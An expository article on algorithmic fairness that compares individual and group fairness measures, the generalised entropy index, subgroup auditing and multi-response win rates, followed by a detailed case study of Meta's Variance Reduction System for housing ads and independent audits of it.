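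Designers can also ask people which cases are similar. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that experts score the similarity of a small sample of pairs. Because no method based on such a sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, the paper aims for a weaker guarantee. Fleisher adds that experts may share biases. If most of them take a question less seriously when it is in dialect, a larger panel will produce a more precise score with the same error. *Proceed with Caution* argues that, against a background of structural injustice, algorithms alone lack a sufficiently nuanced model of which cases are similar, and that people have to make this judgement.

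### Equal groups with unequal members

Suppose two policies each serve four users, two in each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap between groups | Entropy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 5, 5 | 1, 9 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Second policy | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 2 | 0.02 |

The first policy has no group gap, although one user gets nine times as much as another. The second has a gap, but the four users' benefits are much closer together. The last column is the *generalised entropy index*, which Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrow from research on income inequality:

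$$E_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^{\,\alpha} \;-\; 1\right), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{b_i}{\mu}$$

Here ρᵢ is person i's benefit bᵢ divided by μ, the average benefit of all n people, and α can be any number except 0 and 1. The examples use α = 2. For the first policy, the squared ratios are 1, 1, 0.04 and 3.24. Their average is 1.32, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 gives 0.16.

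The index splits exactly into two parts:

$$E_\alpha = \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,\rho_g^{\,\alpha}\, E_\alpha(g)}_{\text{within groups}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\Big(\sum_g p_g\,\rho_g^{\,\alpha} \;-\; 1\Big)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

Here p_g is group g's share of all people, ρ_g is its average benefit divided by μ, and E_α(g) is the index for the group's members alone. The second part is what the index would be if everyone got their group's average. The first policy's index of 0.16 comes entirely from inequality within groups, while the second policy's 0.02 comes entirely from inequality between them.

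The running example can also be split this way. Suppose individual benefits have a standard deviation of 3 in both groups under every policy:

| Policy | Between groups | Within groups | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| R | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| Q | 0.002 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| L | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Moving from R to Q nearly closes the gap between the groups but raises total inequality. The average falls from 7.2 to 5.8, so the same spread among individuals is larger relative to that average. For the same reason, L ranks last on the index, although it has no group gap. The index also requires a benefit scale with a meaningful zero.

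Speicher and colleagues used COMPAS data about 5,786 defendants to test splitting overall unfairness into a part between groups and a part within them. They assigned a benefit of 2 to someone whom a classifier wrongly rated low-risk, 1 to someone it rated correctly and 0 to someone it wrongly rated high-risk. For one standard classifier, overall unfairness reached about 0.6 at some cutoffs, while the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01. As they tightened a constraint that equalises one type of error between white and non-white defendants, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and overall inequality also rose over part of the range.

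Group gaps can matter even though they account for only a small share of the index. Any classifier that makes mistakes will give some people a benefit of 0 and others a benefit of 2, so individual errors dominate the index even if they are random. When a service answers the same person hundreds of times, random errors largely even out, but a disadvantage that affects every answer to group B does not. An index of accumulated benefit would therefore suit a chatbot better than one calculated from single answers.

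### When closing a gap means treating similar people differently

Individual fairness can also leave a large gap between groups. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a lender has two credit offers, one better than the other. In a population of 1,000, a minority has 100 members. Credit scores divide people into two clusters, and people in the same cluster are almost identical for the lender's purposes:

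| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 90 | 90 |
| Higher scores | 10 | 810 |

If only people with higher scores see the better offer, 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see it. Suppose instead that people in the lower cluster see it with probability q₀ and those in the higher cluster with probability q₁. The gap between the groups is then

$$(0.1\,q_0 + 0.9\,q_1) - (0.9\,q_0 + 0.1\,q_1) = 0.8\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

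The gap is zero only if q₀ and q₁ are equal, which means the lender ignores credit scores. The lender could show the better offer to 90% of each group while still using scores for the majority only by showing it to 80 low-scoring members of the minority and none of the 90 majority members with the same scores.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap an individually fair system can leave between two groups equals the *earthmover distance* between them. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the mix of people in the other. In the example, 80% of the minority would have to move from the lower cluster to the higher one. If the clusters are a distance of 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.8, and so is the largest possible gap. When both groups contain a similar mix of people, this distance is small, so individual fairness keeps the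 groups close to parity.

When the groups differ, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring parity and relaxing the similarity condition between groups, while keeping it within each group. Their method matches members of the minority to members of the majority, keeping the total distance between matches as small as possible, and treats the minority members like their matches. They also consider changing d so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority.

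Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals conflict most when the benefit is scarce, as with places in a feed or time with a human adviser. A chatbot, by contrast, can often close a gap between two groups by improving its answers to one without giving anyone in the other worse answers.

### Whether the conflict is real

Speicher and colleagues treat the conflict as real and measure it, which lets a designer quantify the trade-off. In the four-user example, both policies have an average benefit of 5, so total benefit is the same for both. If the reward subtracts both parts of the index, the first policy gets the higher reward only when inequality between groups is weighted more than eight times as heavily as inequality within them.

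Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness measures rest on the same principles, and that both depend on a judgement about why groups differ. Suppose applicants from one group score an average of 100 points lower on an admissions test. A college that attributes the gap to unequal circumstances can require equal admission rates, or add 100 points to those applicants' scores before deciding which applicants are similar. A college that attributes the gap to free choices can compare raw scores, or require only that its predictions be equally well calibrated in both groups.

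| Cause of the group difference | Measure for individuals | Measure for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances | Similarity after adjusting for group | Demographic parity |
| Personal choices | Similarity of raw features | Equal calibration |

On this view, conflict arises when someone takes one measure from each row. This explains the credit example well, since the dispute there is about whether equal scores make two people similar. It is less helpful with the four users. Everyone may agree that all four deserve the same, but if the designer can't give each of them 5, the designer must still choose between a group gap and a wider spread.

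Adding 100 points to every score in a group also overcompensates members who had excellent schooling and undercompensates those who had the worst. Binns similarly argues that individual fairness still means judging people by features they share with others, so it works like group fairness with very small groups. Someone who wants a decision based on their own circumstances may need a human to make it.

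Fleisher goes further and argues that individual fairness fails as a definition of fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but capable applicants can still complain that it treated them unfairly. The definition also depends on moral judgements that it does not supply. Fleisher compares a system that favours white applicants because racism makes them more likely to succeed with one that adds points to Black applicants' scores to correct for unequal test preparation. Both systems satisfy the definition if each is given a suitable similarity metric d. Finally, some values may have no common scale, and then no single number can express how similar two people are.

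The example of the college that rejects everyone is a stronger objection to the definition than to the penalty, because including total benefit in the reward gives the system an incentive to help people. The objection about moral judgements applies to both. Fleisher still recommends individual fairness as one tool among several and suggests combining it with group measures, which can detect biases that appear only when many decisions are examined together.

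### Protecting many overlapping subgroups

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) propose a compromise between group and individual fairness that needs no similarity measure. They require approximate parity for every subgroup that a chosen class of rules can describe, such as "women over 60 who write in a dialect", in order to catch disparities that appear only in combinations of attributes. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common fairness methods often satisfy constraints on single attributes but substantially violate them for combinations.

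The training method is a game between two algorithms. A learner proposes a system, and an auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation. The learner then adjusts the system to reduce the violations found so far, and the steps repeat. In a reward, this would work like a fairness penalty whose target group changes during training.

Finding an unfairly treated subgroup is the difficult step. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is essentially as hard as finding a rule that predicts the system's decisions better than chance. No known algorithm can find such a rule efficiently in every case, though ordinary machine learning often works in practice.

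The amount of data needed depends mostly on how small the subgroups are. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 subgroups if each attribute can be fixed at yes, fixed at no, or left open. Suppose benefits run from 0 to 1 and the designer wants to know a subgroup's average to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the designer needs about 184 sampled members of that subgroup. Estimating all 59,049 averages that accurately at once requires about 734 members from each subgroup, only four times as many. But if a subgroup makes up 1% of users, finding 734 members takes a random sample of about 73,000 people, and if it makes up 0.1%, the sample must be ten times larger.

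Kearns and colleagues avoid part of this problem by multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. A gap of 0.5 for 1% of users counts as 0.005, so the method gives little protection to very small subgroups. Dividing the population further also brings group fairness closer to individual equality. Speicher and colleagues prove that combining attributes never reduces the between-group part of the entropy index. In the first four-user policy, putting the users with 1 and 9 into separate groups raises that part from 0 to 0.16, the index's full value.

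### Whether personalisation removes the conflict

Tailoring answers can remove the part of the conflict that comes from people wanting different things. In the running example, a system that gave each group its best service would provide 9 to A and 5 to B. Both groups would be better off than under R, and neither would be worse off than under P or Q. A gap of 4 would remain because the system can't serve B as well as A. With a gap penalty of λ above 0.8, Q would still score higher than the tailored service, although it gives A three points less and B no more.

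Personalisation is compatible with individual fairness if the designer compares how much users benefit rather than the text of the answers they get. For example, two similar pupils can get different explanations and learn equally well. However, personalisation can change things that should stay the same, such as whether a medical answer is correct. It also depends on knowing what each user wants, and personalised reward models often predict unusual users' choices less accurately. Finally, it doesn't create more of a scarce benefit. A music feed that suits every listener perfectly still has to divide exposure among musicians.

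### Offering several responses

A system that does not know what a user wants can offer several responses and let the user choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) measure how well this works by a *win rate*, the probability that a random user likes at least one of the model's k responses as much as or more than a single response from any rival model. They prove that some model can guarantee a win rate of at least k/(k + 1), and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is 50% with one response, 67% with two, 80% with four and 90% with nine.

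The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one response and a random user chooses the best. In a symmetric equilibrium, all the players draw their responses from the same policy, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can win more often by switching policies, so a response from any other policy beats k draws from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

Cai and Zheng examine Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy whose single responses win at least half of their comparisons with those of any other policy. If 51% of users prefer one answer to every alternative, the policy always produces that answer. Drawing ten responses then yields ten copies, so the guaranteed win rate stays near 50%.

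A policy can have a high win rate and still serve a minority poorly. Suppose 80% of users want a direct answer, 20% want a detailed one, and the model draws two responses independently. The equilibrium policy writes a detailed answer a third of the time. Its win rate is 91% against either kind of answer, but users who want a detailed answer don't get one 44% of the time, compared with 11% for users who want a direct answer. Always writing one answer of each kind would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because they fit existing training methods and can run in parallel, and because planned sets of responses have no better worst-case guarantee.

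The guarantee requires the model to sometimes offer any response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users like best. A group with 20% of users therefore needs the model to offer five responses to be sure that its favorite will sometimes be among them, and a group with 0.1% needs 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that the rival offers a single response, and it falls to 50% if the rival draws k responses too. If a model is trained to offer four responses but shows only one, its guaranteed win rate is 20%, because its responses are more varied than a single-response model's should be.

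The result assumes that preferences follow one of several standard models, including fixed rankings, and that the user or an automatic selector picks the best response. Users may not want to read five answers, and they may pick a flattering answer over a correct one. A selector may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Cai and Zheng did not test the method on language models.

Extra responses do not help when everyone shares the same outcome. A forum needs one moderation rule, and only one song can be first on a shared playlist. The guarantee for a single response is 50%, which a system can meet by always favoring the same 51% of users. Groups can take turns if the decision recurs, as with the playlist. Otherwise, the designer still has to decide how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

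## The fairness reward in Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over how its algorithms choose who sees housing ads. To settle the case, Meta trained a controller on a fairness reward and applied it to housing ads across the US. Meta had to choose groups, a benefit, a reference point, a measure of disparity and a reward. Outside researchers have since tested the result.

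### The lawsuit and the settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as adults within 15 miles of a city, and Meta's algorithms select which of those people see the ad. According to the Justice Department, these algorithms used information about people's sex and race to predict who would find an ad relevant. The people who saw a housing ad therefore differed in sex and race from those eligible to see it, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the case as the first in which the government challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

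Meta paid $115,054 and stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the difference between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that actually sees it, not the statistical measure of spread. Meta's engineers describe the system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

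### Groups, benefit and baseline

The VRS compares men with women, using the gender users report. It also compares Black, Hispanic, white and other users. Meta has no record of users' race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode using census statistics. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that errors in such estimates can hide disparities, as random mislabelling did in the running example.

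The system checks gender and race separately, so it can miss disparities between combinations of the two, such as when an ad reaches only Black women and white men. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) criticises this gap and the lack of protection for other traits, such as disability and national origin.

The benefit is an *impression*, which is one showing of an ad to one user. The reference point for group g is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the last 30 days, from any advertiser:

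$$e_g = \frac{\sum_{u \in E_g} m_u}{\sum_{u \in E} m_u}$$

Here E is the eligible audience, E_g is the part of E in group g, and m_u is the number of impressions that user u received. If an audience has equal numbers of women and men, but each woman saw 300 ads last month and each man saw 200, the women's target is 60%.

This target is a status quo baseline. One practical reason for using it is that people can see an ad only while they use the apps. But if a group received few ads in the past, its target is low too, and Ebadolahi argues that fairness goals should not depend on past delivery. Timmaraju and colleagues defend the baseline, arguing that it does not depend on Meta's ranking algorithms and keeps ads reasonably relevant. It does depend on the advertiser's choice of area, because an ad aimed at a mostly white area gets a mostly white target. Meta's minimum radius of 15 miles in the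 US makes it harder for advertisers to single out a neighbourhood.

### The measure and the reward

The variance of an ad is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the ad's impressions, d_g, and its target:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |d_g - e_g|$$

Without the half, the formula would count each misplaced impression twice, once for the group that got it and once for the group that did not. The table gives an invented example for race:

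| Group | Target | Actual share | Difference | Reward per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25% | 12% | −13 | +1 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 19% | −1 | +1 |
| White | 45% | 58% | +13 | −1 |
| Other | 10% | 11% | +1 | −1 |

The differences add up to 28 points. The variance is half that, 14%, so this ad would exceed the settlement's 10% limit. The limit is loose for small groups. If Black users' target were 8%, an ad that no Black user saw could still meet the limit, with a variance of 8%.

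Levelling down can also score well on this measure. In the running example, L is the only policy that gives group B exactly its 20% share of the total benefit, so it would rank first with a variance of zero. A 10% limit would exclude only P.

The last column of the table shows the reward. The controller receives it after each batch of impressions:

$$R = -\sum_g \text{sign}(d_g - e_g)\; n_g$$

Here n_g is the number of impressions in the batch that went to group g. Meta measures the differences before the batch begins. The reward adds one for each impression to an under-served group and subtracts one for each impression to an over-served group. If women are under-served and a batch of 100 impressions gives 60 to women and 40 to men, the reward is 60 − 40 = 20.

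The formula uses only the sign of the gap, so the reward is 20 whether women were one point or thirty points below their target. In the table, an impression to a Hispanic user gets the same reward as one to a Black user, although Black users are 13 times as far below their target. Unlike maximin or generalised Gini welfare, the reward therefore gives no extra priority to worse-off groups.

Ignoring the size of the gap can also cause the controller to overshoot. Suppose an ad has had 1,000 impressions, 49% of them to women, and the target is 50%. The controller's reward is highest if all of the next 100 go to women, which raises their share to 53.6%. Men are then under-served, so the signs in the reward switch. These swings shrink as the ad gets more impressions.

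Using the sign helps when measurements are imprecise. Meta adds random noise to the impression counts to protect privacy, but the sign of a large gap will usually still be correct.

Every batch contains the same number of impressions, so the reward does not depend on how many different people saw the ad, how long the batch took or what it cost the advertiser.

### How the controller changes an auction

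Ads compete for each slot in an auction. The VRS multiplies one part of an ad's bid:

$$\text{total bid} = \text{advertiser's bid} \times \text{multiplier} + \text{quality}$$

The quality term reflects the user's experience of the ad. A housing ad with a bid of 5 and a quality of 2 has a total of 7. To match a rival with a total of 10, its bid must be multiplied by (10 − 2)/5 = 1.6. Meta uses one fixed multiplier rather than calculating one for each auction. The multiplier is large enough that it would have put a housing ad first in about 40% of past auctions. A second version of the system also lowers bids, with a multiplier that would have put the ad last about 85% of the time.

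The controller receives the signs of the ad's gaps and a list of numbers from a click-prediction model that summarises the user's activity, but not the user's gender or race. It can do better than chance only if those numbers help to predict the user's group. Leaving gender and race out of the input protects privacy, but the system still works by treating people differently according to information that helps to predict their gender and race.

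Meta observes the reward only for a whole batch of impressions, so the controller must estimate how much each impression contributed. A neural network predicts a value for each impression, and training adjusts it until the predictions for a batch add up to roughly the batch's reward. Over many batches, the network learns which kinds of user tend to bring higher rewards when a given group is under-served. The controller raises the bid when the predicted value is positive. It does not need to plan ahead, because its choices do not affect which user arrives next.

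Meta trains one controller for gender and another for race, and gives their outputs equal votes. If the outputs disagree, the system makes no adjustment. Timmaraju and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the attribute with the larger gap, but equal votes worked better.

Conflicts between the controllers matter more in the version that lowers bids, because it replaces "no adjustment" with a lower bid. Suppose women and Black users are both under-served. Both controllers would raise the bid for a Black woman, but only one would raise it for a Black man or a white woman. If this version also lowers the bid when the controllers are tied, the bid falls for the Black man and the white woman, although each belongs to an under-served group.

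### Meta's tests and the compliance targets

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation and then in a two-week live test. They counted the housing ads with a variance above 10%, among those with at least 300 impressions. The table shows how much the share of such ads fell:

| Version | Simulation, gender | Simulation, race | Live, gender | Live, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 51% | 54% | 30% |
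| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

These figures are reductions in the share of ads that missed the variance limit, not in variance itself. If 20% of ads had missed the limit for gender, a 76% cut would leave just under 5%. An ad whose variance falls from 11% to 9% contributes to the cut, but one whose variance falls from 40% to 11% does not, because it still misses the limit.

Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the weaker live results to the demands of production and an imperfect simulator of the auctions. Lowering bids helped in every test, but it is also the part of the system most likely to level down, because keeping an ad from an over-served user does not by itself show the ad to anyone else.

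In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit. A consultancy, Guidehouse, checks them. Imana and colleagues note that Meta proposed and pays the firm, subject to the government's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024, for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

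| Limit on variance | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. Chance accounts for some of the failures among small ads. If every impression were equally likely to go to a woman or a man and the target were 50%, about 7% of ads with exactly 300 impressions would still exceed the 5% limit, compared with about 0.1% of ads with 1,000 impressions.

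Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's figures exactly, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the rule for estimating race. Meta sometimes met its targets only narrowly. In the Guidehouse report for January to April 2024, 81.4% of ads with at least 300 impressions met the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%.

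### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues evaluated the VRS without access to Meta's data. They ran each ad twice, once with the label "housing", which they inferred would switch the VRS on, and once without it. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

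Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from the location of each impression. They built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, choosing only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others. Each audience list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Combining six ads, two attributes and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

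The system worked as the settlement intended, reducing variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction, because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's targets, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS. This could make the system look better than it is, because an ad's audience is likely to be close to the average of its own set. But they also checked the makeup of the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to accounts. This group was 43% Black and 55% female, almost the same as the estimated targets of 42% and 55%, which makes the finding much more credible.

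With the VRS, ads had fairer audiences but reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. At that rate, a landlord who had been spending $1,000 would have to spend about $1,120 to reach as many people as before, or accept a smaller audience.

Without the VRS, the hair product ad went mostly to Black users and women. In four of the ad's six pairs, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared. In a fifth pair, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's. The supposedly under-served group was therefore often worse off, even though its share of the audience had improved.

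The direction of the changes in cost and reach is more certain than their size. The two copies of each ad ran on separate audiences to avoid competing with each other, so they may have faced different rival advertisers. The housing label may also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS. The budgets were tiny, so a large campaign might lose more or less of its reach.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested the extension with the hair product ad on three audiences. Black users received 43% to 44% of the ad's impressions when it was labeled as a housing ad. They received 55% to 60% when it was labeled as a job or credit ad, close to the 60% to 65% they received when it had no label. The test used only one ad, so it is weak evidence about a whole category, but it suggests that the binding targets made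 a difference.

### What the settlement's terms allow

Imana and colleagues also object to the terms themselves, which Meta could meet without improving anyone's access to housing ads.

The reward counts a repeat view as much as a view by someone new. If women and men each have a target of 50%, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. A second or third view can be worth something, because people overlook ads, but the hundredth is worth very little. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached rather than views.

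The targets also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. They allow Meta to miss the 10% limit for race on 19% of ads, and those could be the largest ones. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, and found that the largest 19% of the ads had 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its target by correcting only the ads of small advertisers, leaving most impressions uncorrected.

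There is no evidence that Meta did this. The Justice Department said the VRS would operate on all housing ads, so switching it off for large advertisers would break the agreement. In Guidehouse's results, ads with more than 1,000 impressions also met the limits slightly more often than all ads with at least 300, but that is weak evidence about ads with a million impressions. Separate targets for small, medium and large campaigns would settle the matter, and Imana and colleagues recommend something similar.

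Finally, the terms allow levelling down, because Meta can meet the limits by showing an ad to fewer people in the over-served group without showing it to more people in the other group. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the system not reduce an ad's total impressions. They also suggest changing how Meta prices these ads so that the company shares the cost with advertisers.

### Splitting the budget instead

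To find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. They show these results in charts but do not report an average gain.

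The result is good evidence that an audience can become fairer without becoming smaller, but weaker evidence that splitting campaigns could replace the VRS, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. If 1,000 impressions cost $4 for men and $6 for women, spending $5 on each group buys 1,250 impressions for men and 833 for women, a split of 60 to 40. The reported results cover only reach and cost, so they do not show how often the split campaigns would have met the 10% limit.

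Splitting also requires a group label for every user before the campaign starts. Housing advertisers cannot split by gender or race themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by either. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta do it for them, using the estimates it already makes for the VRS. Meta would then select individuals by estimated race, which its engineers tried to avoid by keeping race out of the controller's input. But an advertiser could see how much of the budget went to each group, whereas the VRS changes bids without notifying the advertiser.

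### After the settlement's term

The settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026. According to the Clearinghouse, as of November 2025 the court's docket had no entry after January 2023, so the court had not extended the term by then. Unless it did so later, the court's oversight and Meta's duty to meet the targets have ended.

Meta kept its restrictions on targeting. Under its *Special Ad Categories* rules, updated in May 2026, advertisers must label housing ads and cannot target them by gender or use audiences modelled on their existing customers. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page on these categories was still online in September 2026.

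These rules limit whom an advertiser can target, while the VRS acts later, in the auction. The rules do not mention the VRS, so they do not show whether Meta still uses it. Advertisers could test this by repeating the paired campaigns. If the housing label no longer brings an ad's audience closer to the eligible audience, Meta has probably weakened the system or switched it off.
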